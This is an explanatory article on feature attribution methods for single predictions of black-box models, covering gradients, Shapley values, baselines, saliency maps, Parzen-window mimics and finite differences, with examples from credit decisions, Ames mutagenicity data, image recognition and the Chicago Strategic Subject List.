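# Explaining single predictions of black-box models with input gradients and input influence

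## What it means to explain one prediction by its inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it mattered to the result. Researchers have applied them to models that recognise objects in photographs, screen chemical compounds for the risk of mutations, or predict which borrowers will default. The methods define "mattered" in different ways, and changing the definition can reverse the ranking of the inputs.

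Lenders and loan applicants both have uses for such a list. In the United States, a bank that uses a model to turn down a loan application must send a notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For the applicant, an explanation can expose discrimination or a mistake in the file, as *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick) points out, and it can show what to work on before applying again.

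### The basic terms

The bank's trained model is a black box, meaning that we can run it on any inputs and read its outputs, but its inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. An input, or feature, is one of the variables the model receives, such as income, a pixel or a word. Let x be all of one applicant's inputs and xᵢ a single one of them.

The model computes a score f(x) from x, for instance the probability that the applicant will default. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. In the credit setting that Shanklin and colleagues describe, the creditor refuses everyone whose predicted default probability is above a cutoff. An explanation of the score does not necessarily explain the decision. If the cutoff is 0.20, applicants with scores of 0.21 and 0.60 are both refused, and an input could change the second applicant's score substantially without changing the outcome.

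The gradient needs a little calculus. Take one input, change it by a very small amount, leave the other inputs alone, and divide the change in the score by the change in the input. The result is a slope. If an extra $100 of yearly income lowers this applicant's default probability by 0.0002, the slope for income is −0.000002 per dollar. In symbols, the slope for input i is the value that

[f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x)] / h

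approaches as h shrinks towards zero. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each input. It belongs to a particular point: unless the model is linear, an extra $100 may do a good deal for someone earning $15,000 and nothing at all for someone earning $300,000.

Larger changes to the inputs are described as interventions. An intervention replaces the values of one or more inputs and leaves the others unchanged. The replacement values come from a baseline, which is the input, or distribution of inputs, that the input under explanation is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reduce the choice of baseline to the question "Compared to what?" and list common answers, including an input of all zeros, the population average, a draw from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy. For a refused borrower, a natural comparison is someone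 who passed, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses passing applicants in this way. The choice of baseline can reverse an input's apparent effect. An income of $40,000 will usually count against an applicant when the reference person earns $60,000, and in the applicant's favour when the reference person earns $25,000.

An attribution is the list of numbers itself. It helps only readers who understand the inputs, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) states explicitly. Readers can easily understand income or years of credit history, but they may not understand a single pixel or a variable that an earlier program computed.

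### Sensitivity, influence and contribution

"Which inputs mattered?" can mean at least three things. Sensitivity is how fast the score f(x) changes when an input changes slightly, and the gradient measures it. Influence is how much the score changes when the input is replaced, that is, f(x) minus the score after the replacement. Contribution is the input's share of the difference between f(x) and the score f(x′) of a baseline x′. These shares should add up to the whole difference, so most methods that report contributions aim for completeness, the property that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).

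Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs differently, even in a linear model with two inputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with a formula for a person's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would add more to the final capital if placed in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct because the slopes measure the effect of investing another dollar, while the contributions measure how much of the final capital came from the money already invested.

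*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, notes that sensitivity (the slope) has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output. A ranking of inputs by slope therefore depends on the units in which each input is recorded. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its slope by a thousand without changing the model's predictions. Multiplying a slope by a change in the input gives a change in the score, but the result is only an estimate when the function is curved.

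The geoscience study uses the example of sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point where both inputs are 0. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the whole output of 1 seems to come from x₂, the input with zero slope. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes an unstated baseline. Against a baseline of all zeros, x₂ contributes nothing because it is already 0. It contributes 1 only against a baseline where the cosine is 0, such as x₂ = π/2. One advantage of sensitivity is that it needs no baseline.

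Influence and contribution are equal in the investment example, where removing the first investment lowers the total by $105,000. They differ when inputs interact. Shanklin and colleagues construct a credit case on the log-odds scale, a stretched version of probability, where higher scores mean a worse application. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Correcting either problem in the interacting pair removes the full 4, so each has an influence of 4. The four influences sum to 13.5, which counts the joint effect twice. The gap between this applicant and one with none of the four problems is 9.5.

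A method that reports contributions has to split the 4 between the two inputs. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the effect of adding an input over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. It gives 2 to each of the two inputs, and the total is 9.5. But a notice that lists only two reasons then names delinquency and inquiries, and omits both of the factors whose correction would help most. If the entry for credit use was a clerical error, nothing in the notice suggests that the applicant should check it.

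Influence has a blind spot of its own. Suppose that a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Replacing one leaves the penalty in place, so each has an influence of zero, although together they account for all of it. I<br>

n both cases the numbers are correct answers to different questions, which is why an attribution means little until its author says which question it answers and against what baseline. Sarpong and Commey draw the general conclusion that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

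All three quantities describe the model, not the world. Raising an applicant's income in a query leaves their savings and debts unchanged, whereas a real pay rise would probably change those too. A large influence on the predicted risk of default also doesn't show that the input causes defaults. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a ladder of three questions: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. The refused applicant is asking the last question. Anyone with query access can answer it for the model's inputs by running the model again, but nobody can answer it for changes in the applicant's life from the model alone.

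### One prediction or a whole data set

A local explanation concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model over a whole population, typically by ranking the inputs by average importance. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a person singled out for a visit by a predictive policing system wants a local explanation, while an oversight agency may want to know how much race affects the system's decisions overall.

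An input's importance for one prediction can differ sharply from its importance over the whole data set. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with points on a plane, where one class fills a right-angled triangle. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are equally important over the data as a whole. Both matter near the triangle's long side and its corners, but along either of the other two sides the classification depends almost entirely on one. Opposite effects can also cancel in an average. If increasing an input raises the score for half the applicants and lowers it equally for the rest, the average slope is zero. Joshi and colleagues also warn against generalizing from individual cases, because a model's sensitivity to a feature in a few tested cases does not establish that the feature plays the same role elsewhere.

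The literature also uses "local" and "global" in a second sense. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and comparisons with a baseline "global" ones, even when both concern the same single prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes the size of the change to the input from the number of predictions being explained. Below, "local" always means one prediction. "Influence" has a second sense too, because influence functions in statistics measure how removing a training example alters the fitted model, rather than how an input affects a prediction.

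### What each method needs to see

An outsider may see only labels, such as "approved" and "refused". Gradients then fail because the slope of a decision is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the cutoff, where the decision jumps. Baehrens and colleagues get round this by fitting a smoother model to the black box's labels and taking that model's gradient. Another method, which works with labels alone, is to replace an input many times at random and count how often the decision changes. Datta and colleagues' Quantitative Input Influence includes a measure of this kind. Random replacement requires a data set to draw the replacements from, as well as access to the model.

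If the model returns scores, one can measure how far each replacement moves the output, even when the decision doesn't change. One can also approximate a slope by changing an input slightly, or compute each input's share from many replacements.

Computing exact gradients usually requires the model's formula or code, so the model is a black box only in the sense that it is too complex to read. This access makes the computation faster. In a neural network, one forward pass computes the score, and one backward pass computes the slopes for all the inputs. Replacing inputs one at a time requires a separate run for each, and Ancona and colleagues reported in 2017 that methods of this type could take hours for a single image.

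### Two lines of origin

The methods come from sensitivity analysis and from the measurement of voting power in game theory. Sensitivity analysis studies how a system's output responds to changes in its inputs. By 1988 Horvitz, Breese and Henrion were using it to explain the conclusions of expert systems, removing pieces of evidence to find which ones affected the result. Baehrens and colleagues place their gradients in the same tradition. In game theory, a voter's power can differ from the voter's weight. In American presidential elections, California and Texas have more electors, but swing states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio tend to have more power over the outcome. Datta and colleagues treat inputs as voters and the model's classification as the election result, and measure each input's influence with the Shapley value, which dates from 1953.

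### A two-input example

A small function makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. Let the score be

f(a, b) = a × b²,

with a and b between 0 and 1, and let the prediction to explain be the one at a = b = 1, where the score is 1. The inputs interact, since the effect of changing a depends on the value of b, and the score is curved in b, so a slope at one point does not describe the whole range. Both features are common in real models, and both give the methods room to disagree. Later sections compute the attributions of a and b by each method.

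## The gradient of the prediction as an explanation

The gradient is the simplest explanation to define because it needs no baseline or replacement values. Baehrens and colleagues gave two definitions of what they called an explanation vector, one for any number of classes and one for only two classes. The two definitions can give opposite signs for the same prediction.

### Two definitions

The first definition starts from an ideal. The Bayes classifier is the rule that picks the most probable class at every point according to the true probabilities, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Let g\*(x₀) be the class it picks for x₀, the input under explanation. Keep that class fixed, let the input x move, and follow the probability that the true class Y is some other one. Definition 1 is the gradient of this probability at x₀:

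ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g\*(x₀) | X = x), taken at x = x₀.

The vector ζ has one entry per input and points away from the predicted class. A positive entry means that a small increase in that input makes the predicted class less likely. With three or more classes, the entry does not show which of the other classes become more likely. The 2010 journal version by Baehrens and colleagues has g\*(x) in place of g\*(x₀), which matters only on the border between two classes.

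Nobody has the true probabilities, so for models with two classes the authors use the model's own. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the positive class, Definition 2 is simply

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x₀.

Here a positive entry means that increasing the input raises the probability of the positive class, whichever class the model predicted.

Definitions 1 and 2 can differ in sign even when both use the model's probabilities. When the model predicts the negative class, the probability of the other class is p(x), and the two vectors are equal. When it predicts the positive class, the probability of the other class is 1 − p(x), whose gradient is −η. Suppose a lender's positive class is "will default" and an applicant has a default probability of 0.7. If another $1,000 of debt raises that probability by 0.02, the entry for debt is +0.02 under Definition 2 and −0.02 under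 Definition 1. Both are correct, but someone who expects the other convention will mistake the direction of debt's effect.

Each entry in the gradient is a rate, in probability per unit of its input. When several inputs change slightly at once, the change in the score is approximately the sum of each entry times the change in its input. The gradient points in the direction in which p(x) increases fastest. Baehrens and colleagues see an advantage over methods that vary one input at a time, because the gradient covers every weighted combination of small changes. However, it adds the inputs' separate effects, so it misses any effect that appears only when two inputs change together.

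The example f(a, b) = a × b² shows why a slope can be a poor estimate for large changes. Its gradient is (b², 2ab), which equals (1, 2) at a = b = 1. From there, lowering a by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01, and lowering b by 0.01 lowers it by 0.0199, very close to the 0.02 that the slope implies. But halving b lowers the score by 0.75, while the slope implies 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the score by 1, although the slope for b implies 2. So b matters about twice as much as a for small changes, but the two matter equally for complete removal.

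### The gradient of a Gaussian process classifier

Baehrens and colleagues worked out the formula for Gaussian process classification, a method that was then among the strongest for drug discovery data. Such a model first computes an underlying value for each input, positive for one class and negative for the other, and it computes this value as a range instead of a single number. The range has a mean m(x) and a variance v(x), which is small near the training examples and larger far from them. The probability of the positive class is

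p(x) = Φ(z), with z = m(x) / √(1 + v(x)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The variance pulls the probability towards one half. With m = 1.2 and no variance, p is 0.88. With m = 1.2 and v = 0.44, z falls to 1 and p to 0.84.

Differentiating p(x) gives

∇p = φ(z) × [ ∇m / √(1 + v) − m ∇v / (2(1 + v)^(3/2)) ],

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The formula has three working parts.

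The first term in the brackets reflects how the mean changes. The mean is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, m(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where the similarity k shrinks with distance and the weight αᵢ comes from training. Moving x towards an example raises the mean if the example's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The slope of m for each input is the sum of these effects over all the training examples, and nearby examples usually contribute most.

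The second term depends on how the input changes the variance. When m is positive, moving x into a less familiar region raises the variance, which by itself lowers the predicted probability and can outweigh a gain from the mean. For example, with m = 1.2 and v = 0.44 as before, an input that raises m at a rate of 0.3 and v at a rate of 0.8 gives a first term of 0.25 and a second term of 0.28. The entry in the explanation vector is therefore slightly negative, although the input pushes the underlying value towards the positive class. An explanation that reports only this entry does not show that the changes in mean and variance have opposite effects on the prediction.

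The factor φ(z) scales every entry equally. It is 0.40 when p = 0.5 and about 0.003 when p = 0.999, so confident predictions have very short explanation vectors. This scaling preserves the ranking of inputs within one prediction, but it gives borderline cases more weight in comparisons and averages across predictions.

These methods give one vector per prediction but don't show how well the data determine it. Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, obtained a distribution for each slope by using the fact that the derivative of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process. A slope whose distribution straddles zero should not count as evidence that the input raises or lowers the prediction. The calculation is exact for regression, but Seitz had to approximate it for classification because the integrals have no closed-form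 solution.

### Testing the idea on mutagenic compounds

In their main experiment, Baehrens and colleagues predicted which chemicals cause mutations in DNA. Drug developers need to screen out these chemicals early, and the standard laboratory check is the Ames test. The team had Ames results for 6,512 compounds. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 of them, half mutagenic and half not, and kept the other 4,512 for testing. They described each compound by how often each of 142 substructures occurs in it.

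The area under the curve on the test compounds was 84%. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen mutagenic compound a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. More recent results are similar. *ToxLens* (2026) reports 83% for its own neural network and cites reference values between 81% and 85% for others, but on a different split of Ames data, so the comparison is only rough.

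The authors then computed the explanation vector of every test compound and compared the entries with a list of known toxic substructures, called toxicophores. Kazius, McGuire and Bursi published the list in 2005. According to *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models*, they derived 29 toxicophores from 4,337 compounds. The chemistry behind many of them is well understood. *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data* explains that some, such as epoxides, belong to reactive groups that can attack DNA, while metabolism must first turn aromatic amines and nitro compounds into more reactive substances.

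The 142 inputs included ten toxicophores. Nine of these had mostly positive gradients, meaning that more of the substructure raised the predicted probability of mutagenicity. Another five inputs were groups known to make certain toxicophores harmless, such as sulfonamides and carboxylic acids, and all five had mostly negative gradients.

Baehrens and colleagues also asked whether a chemist without the list could have discovered these groups. They ranked all 142 inputs by average gradient, from most positive to most negative. The five detoxifying groups had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have had in the last five places. Nine toxicophores ranked near the top, with a mean of 19. The mean would have been 5 if they had filled the first nine places, so a chemist working down the ranking would have found other inputs among them.

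The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds in the data contain it, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect.

Steroids provided the best argument for explaining predictions one at a time. An epoxide group generally makes a molecule mutagenic, and almost all the non-steroids with an epoxide had positive gradients for it, while almost all the steroids with one had gradients just below zero. Toxicologists had described this immunity of steroids in 1983, but the model was not given that information. A single average over all compounds would have hidden the difference. A control comparison between randomly chosen compounds and the rest found no significant difference (p = 0.12).

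They saw a similar but weaker pattern for another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, which also seemed less harmful in steroids. They knew of no discussion of this effect in the pharmaceutical literature. Without laboratory work, the gradients cannot show whether the effect is real or an artifact of the model.

### What agreement with chemistry establishes

The experiment tested what the model had learned, not whether the explanations were accurate about the model. The vector is the exact slope of the probability that the model computes, and it would be just as exact if the model had learned nonsense. The results showed that a classifier trained only on counts and test results had learned regularities that chemists recognise, including an exception for one family of molecules. For the aromatic nitrosamine group, the gradient was near zero because the model does not use the group, even though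 the group matters chemically.

The agreement also does not show that the model relies on the chemical cause. If a harmless substructure often occurs together with a toxic one, a model can give positive slopes to both. Roth (2026), in *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, warns of this for the same data set and describes such attributions as explanations of learned behaviour, not direct evidence of causes.

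Roth trained a random forest and a graph neural network on 6,492 of the compounds, reached areas under the curve of 88% and 85%, and explained the predictions with Shapley values instead of gradients. Aromatic nitro groups, epoxides and aromatic amines were again among the strongest contributors. The pattern therefore does not depend on Gaussian processes or on gradients, though it still rests on one collection of Ames tests. Both models also performed about equally well on compounds with and without a known toxicophore. Much of what they learned must therefore lie outside the list of known toxicophores, and comparing the explanations with that list cannot check it.

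Most of the evidence from 2009 also concerns distributions over thousands of compounds, so it is of little help in deciding whether a chemist should act on the vector for one molecule. The inputs are counts, so a chemist can add only whole epoxides. Adding one changes other counts at the same time, and the probability may change nonlinearly between zero epoxides and one. Baehrens and colleagues wrote that adding toxicophores would increase the predicted probability, which is a claim about whole-number changes. A chemist can check it for a particular molecule by running the model on the altered compound.

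### Where slopes fail

The most awkward failure of the gradient as an explanation is that it can be zero where the model is most certain. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with three clusters of points in a row, the middle one belonging to a different class from the other two. Only the horizontal coordinate matters for the classification. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, and the slope at a peak is zero in every direction. The explanation vector for the most typical member of the class is therefore (0, 0), as if neither coordinate mattered.

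Their remedy is to look at curvature. When the first derivatives vanish, the change in the probability of leaving the class after a small step ε is approximately

½ εᵀHε,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. The step that changes the probability fastest lies along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which in the three-cluster case is the horizontal axis. So the calculation recovers the relevant input but loses the direction. Replacing ε with −ε leaves the formula unchanged, and a move to the left and a move to the right both lead out of the class.

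The second derivatives can also all be zero at a point where the score is not locally constant. In the two-input example, the gradient (b², 2ab) is (0, 0) at a = 1, b = 0. The only nonzero second derivative there is the one for b, which equals 2, so the remedy correctly singles out b. At a = b = 0, the gradient and all the second derivatives are zero, so we can't see from them that the score rises when both inputs rise, to 0.001 at a = b = 0.1 and to 1 at a = b = 1.

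Where the score is constant around an input, derivatives of every order are zero, so no local calculation can show which features mattered. Hard labels are the extreme case, but scores often level off too. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) gives the example of a function that is flat once its input x exceeds 1. The input has plainly made a difference compared with x = 0, but multiplying the slope by the input gives a contribution of zero. Similarly, a loan applicant's income may be the reason for approval, yet be so high that another dollar changes nothing. The smoother mimic model that Baehrens and colleagues fit to a black box's labels can have nonzero slopes where the black box is flat. Integrated gradients add up the slopes on the way from a baseline to the input, so they include the part where the function was still rising.

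Far from the training data, the gradient can point in a misleading direction. A Gaussian process classifier's predicted probability returns to 0.5 where there are no training examples nearby. At the outer edge of a region of negative predictions, moving further out into empty space therefore raises the probability from near 0 towards 0.5, so the gradient points away from all the data, including the positive examples. Following it would lead to an input unlike any in the training data.

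The paper responds that these vectors are too short to see in its plot, and that the inputs with the largest slopes can still be identified. This works for someone who compares lengths across many predictions, but it does little to protect a person who receives a single explanation, especially if the software rescales the entries so that the largest is always 1.

Errors in the data, such as a mislabelled example, can put a small dent in the probability surface that changes the predicted probability a little and its gradient a lot. To reduce this effect, Baehrens and colleagues propose averaging the gradients over a small box around the input. The box has to be wide enough to cancel the effect of the dent but narrow enough to keep the real local structure, so the explanation also depends on the chosen width.

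The slopes also depend on the choice of units. In the mutagenicity experiment, each count was standardised with its mean and variance in the training set, so the slopes refer to a change of one standard deviation rather than one more copy of a substructure. Standardising can change the ranking of substructures. A rare group that adds 0.30 to the probability per copy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 copies, gets a standardised slope of 0.03. A common group that adds only 0.05 per copy, with a standard deviation of 1, gets 0.05 and ranks higher. The direction of steepest ascent also changes, because it depends on which steps in different inputs count as equal. Seitz multiplies each slope by the value of its input, which cancels the unit. The product still depends on where the scale has its zero, so a temperature input would contribute nothing at 0 °C but would contribute something if the same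 temperature were recorded as 32 °F.

### Saliency maps

Four years after the first version of the paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the same idea to image recognition in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They studied a neural network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique earlier.

They reasoned from the linear case. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image I₀ its score for class c is approximately

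S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b,

where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. One backward pass gives w for the whole image. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and the authors kept the largest in absolute value. Displayed as a picture, these values form a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where the smallest change would move the score most.

Simonyan and colleagues' method differs from the explanation vector in two ways. First, it uses the gradient of the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. In describing a companion method, which generates an image to maximise a class score, they explained that a class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to isolate the class in question. Second, they discarded the gradient's sign, so the map shows which pixels the score is sensitive to but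 not whether making a pixel lighter or darker would raise it.

Dropping the gradient's sign loses information, but viewers can easily misread a negative slope as meaning that the input counted against the class. For example, the score x(2 − x) has a slope of −1 at x = 1.5, but the score is 0.75 there and 0 at x = 0, so the input has raised the score relative to an input of zero. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) points out that when a method combines gradients from perturbed inputs, the sign can also depend on the size of the perturbation. It recommends squared gradients for most purposes.

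Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to coincide with the object, and tested this in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They treated the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, used a colour-based segmentation program to assign the remaining pixels, and drew a box around the resulting object. The top-5 error was 46.4%. The winning entry had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained with the positions of objects, while the saliency method used only class labels. The saliency method did better than the group's own entry from the previous year, which had used positions and had an error of 50.0%.

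This is good evidence that the gradient contains information about where the object is, but weaker evidence that the map explains the classification. The segmentation program also helped locate the object, and was added because the map might cover only the object's most distinctive part. A network can also use the background to classify an image, and then a map that covered only the object would be the wrong explanation.

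On many images the maps look like scattered dots that don't line up with anything in the image. Researchers commonly called these dots noise and tried to smooth them away. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) traces much of the speckle to the network's architecture, which makes the function it computes change sharply over short distances. If so, a smoothed map is easier to look at but describes a smoother function than the one that produced the prediction. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports that gradient maps are still widely used, but also cites a series of tests that cast doubt on their reliability.

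## Estimating gradients when only outputs are visible

Companies that offer a model over the internet usually return only its outputs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that users can't obtain gradients through proprietary interfaces. Providers have a reason to withhold gradients, since a single one reveals all the weights of a linear model, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations.

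Other models have no useful gradient even when their code is available. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the majority label among the most similar training examples. A small change in the input usually leaves the same neighbours in place, so the output stays constant until the neighbours change, and then it may jump. A decision tree's output is also constant between its cutoffs, like a thresholded decision.

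A support vector machine, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, has a smooth score, but Baehrens and colleagues show that its slope can point the wrong way. With the usual bell-shaped similarity, the part of the score that depends on the input fades to zero far from the data. Moving outwards from a cluster, away from the other class, can therefore shrink the score as if the point were approaching that class.

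### Fitting a smooth mimic

Baehrens and colleagues' solution is a mimic model whose gradient has a formula. They take a set of examples x₁, …, xₙ and let the black box g label each one. The mimic's probability for class c at a point x is the share of the nearby examples with that label, where closer examples count for more:

p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over examples with g(xᵢ) = c, divided by Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all examples,

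with k(d) = exp(−‖d‖² / 2σ²).

Statisticians call this a Parzen-window estimate. The width σ controls how quickly an example's weight falls with its distance from x. An example at distance σ has 61% of the weight of one at x, and an example at 3σ has about 1%. The labels are the black box's predictions, not real outcomes, because the aim is to explain the black box, including its mistakes. Anyone who can query the black box can label as many new points as they like, which helps because the estimate needs many examples when there are many inputs.

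To choose σ, the authors compare the mimic's most probable class with the black box's label on a set of test points and keep the width with the fewest disagreements. Their Definition 3 is then the gradient of the mimic's probability that a point z belongs to any class other than g(z):

ζ̂(z) = ∂/∂x p̂(y ≠ g(z) | x), taken at x = z.

This is Definition 1 with the mimic's probabilities in place of the unknown true ones, so positive entries again point away from the current label. Using the black box's label g(z) instead of the mimic's keeps the direction consistent with the black box where the two labels differ.

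The full formula in the paper is long, but it can be rearranged as

ζ̂(z) = p(1 − p) × (m_other − m_same) / σ².

Here p is the probability the mimic assigns to a label other than z's, m_same is the weighted average position of the examples that share z's label, and m_other is the weighted average position of the rest. The vector points from the nearby examples with z's label towards the nearby examples with a different label.

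Agreement on labels does not determine the width. Suppose there is one input, with a same-label example at z = 0 and a different-label example at 1. With σ = 1, p is 0.38 and the slope is 0.235. With σ = 0.25, p is 0.0003 and the slope is 0.005. Both mimics give z the correct label, but the first slope is more than forty times the second.

Baehrens and colleagues met this problem when explaining a support vector machine on two-dimensional data. The width that best matched the machine's labels gave useful vectors at the class boundaries but zero vectors inside the classes. A larger width gave vectors inside the classes that pointed to the other class. At a still larger width, the vectors pointed in only two directions, and some pointed the wrong way. They suggest that a width larger than the best-fitting one may be more useful in practice.

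### Iris flowers and handwritten digits

The Iris data set records the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers from three species. Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 4 on 100 of the flowers to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. It misclassified 4 of the 50 test flowers. The best mimic had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%.

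The explanation vectors pointed in different directions for the two other species. Smaller petals distinguished *Iris setosa* from *versicolor*, while larger petals distinguished *Iris virginica* from it. A global ranking could have identified petal size as important, but it could not have given a direction that was right for both species.

The digit test had far more inputs. A support vector machine learned to tell twos from eights in 16 × 16 pixel images, with 100 digits for training and 100 for testing. It made no errors on the training digits and misclassified 5% of the test digits. The mimic, with a width of about 10.25, gave a different label from the support vector machine on 2% of the test digits.

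An explanation vector for a digit is an image showing which pixels to darken or lighten to move the digit towards the other class. For several twos, the vector traced the strokes they needed to become eights. The authors altered each digit in equal steps along its vector. Some twos became recognisable eights, but some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights. The vectors were also less distinct on the test digits than on the training digits. The authors judged these results by eye. They computed each vector only once, at the original digit, so a failure to reach the other class does not prove that the initial direction was wrong.

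The mimic is fitted only to the black box's labels, so two black boxes that give the same labels receive the same explanation, a property Baehrens and colleagues mention. This is reasonable if the models agree everywhere, but in practice we only know that they agree on the examples used. For example, one lender's model might refuse people with low incomes and another might refuse people from certain postcodes, yet both could make the same decision on every applicant in the file. The mimic would then give both models the same vector, although only one of them uses income. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to query the models with unusual combinations, such as a high income in a refused postcode.

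### Labelled examples without queries

Some auditors have a file of past decisions but can't query the model at all. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, asked what an influence measure for this situation should look like. They started from six requirements:

- Shifting the whole data set leaves the influences unchanged.
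- Rotating or reflecting the data rotates or reflects the influence vector in the same way.
- The influences change continuously with the data.
- Swapping the two labels throughout changes nothing.
- The measure is monotonic. If age counts as a reason for someone's refusal, adding an older person whom the lender also refused must not weaken that reason, and adding an older person whom the lender accepted must not strengthen it.
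- The measure is unbiased. If coin flips decide every label except that of the person under explanation, the expected influence of each input is zero.

They proved that a measure meets all six only if it has the form

φ(x) = Σ s(y) × α(‖y − x‖) × (y − x), summed over the other examples y,

where s(y) is +1 if y has the same label as x and −1 if it doesn't, and α is any non-negative function of distance. Each example pulls the vector towards itself if the labels match and pushes it away if they differ. The vector therefore points towards the current label, whereas Definition 3 points away from it.

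The key step in the proof shows that adding an example y can change the vector only along the line between x and y. If the vector changed in any other direction, one could rotate the axes so that y had the same label as x and a larger value of some input, but adding y lowered that input's influence. This would violate monotonicity.

Baehrens and colleagues' Parzen method meets the first four requirements and fails the last two. Adding examples with the same label can lower p, and with it p(1 − p), which flattens the slope even when monotonicity requires that influence not fall. The method is also biased when labels are random. With only two examples, its slope is zero if the labels match and nonzero if they differ, so it doesn't average to zero over random labels. The monotone measure gives equal and opposite vectors in the two cases.

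Whether failing monotonicity is a defect depends on what the number is for. A slope should shrink as a classification becomes more secure. The monotone measure instead adds up evidence for a direction, so it can keep growing as examples accumulate, and its size does not measure a change in probability.

In practice, the two methods can give similar results. Sliwinski and colleagues adapted both to numeric scores and applied them to the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which rated people's risk of involvement in a shooting from 0 to 500. Over more than 8,000 sampled records, the average cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors was at least 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

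The Chicago data also exposed a weakness of both methods, which can assign influence to inputs that the model does not use. The police algorithm did not use race or the year of last police contact. Yet for one person with a score of 346, race had the third largest influence under the monotone measure and the year of last contact had the second largest, because both were correlated with inputs that the algorithm did use. As the authors acknowledge, confirming that race is not an input requires access to the model.

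Both methods also need examples close to the one being explained. On 12,156 pictures of happy and sad faces, they produced plausible vectors for an upright face, in which a bright mouth counted towards happiness. Neither gave a meaningful explanation for a tilted face, because few other faces in the data were tilted.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) attempts to estimate Shapley-style scores without querying the model being explained. It applies a second model, pretrained on tabular data, to recorded inputs and predictions. Any method restricted to such records must give the same scores to two models whose recorded predictions match.

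### Finite differences

If we can query the model and see numeric scores, we can estimate each slope by changing one input by a small step h and dividing the change in the score by h. In the two-input example, lowering b by 0.01 gives an estimate of 1.99, while the true slope is 2. *MAFT* (2024) uses this method to test black-box models for discrimination and shows that the error is proportional to h. Stepping both up and down cancels most of the error but needs two queries for each input.

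A step can be too small to give an accurate estimate. An extra $100 of income lowers the applicant's default probability by 0.0002. If the lender's interface rounds probabilities to three decimals, the displayed probability usually won't change, and the estimated slope will be zero. Occasionally the displayed probability will fall by 0.001, and the estimate will be five times too large.

Decision trees are harder to explain with finite differences because their scores are constant between cutoffs. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) applied the method to an ensemble of trees used to detect malicious circuits in chip designs. With five inputs and a step of 0.01, an explanation took 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 for a method based on Shapley values. But a step of that size gives a slope of zero if it crosses no cutoff, and a slope of 5 if it crosses one where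 the score jumps by 0.05. Neither slope describes how the score responds to changes of a realistic size.

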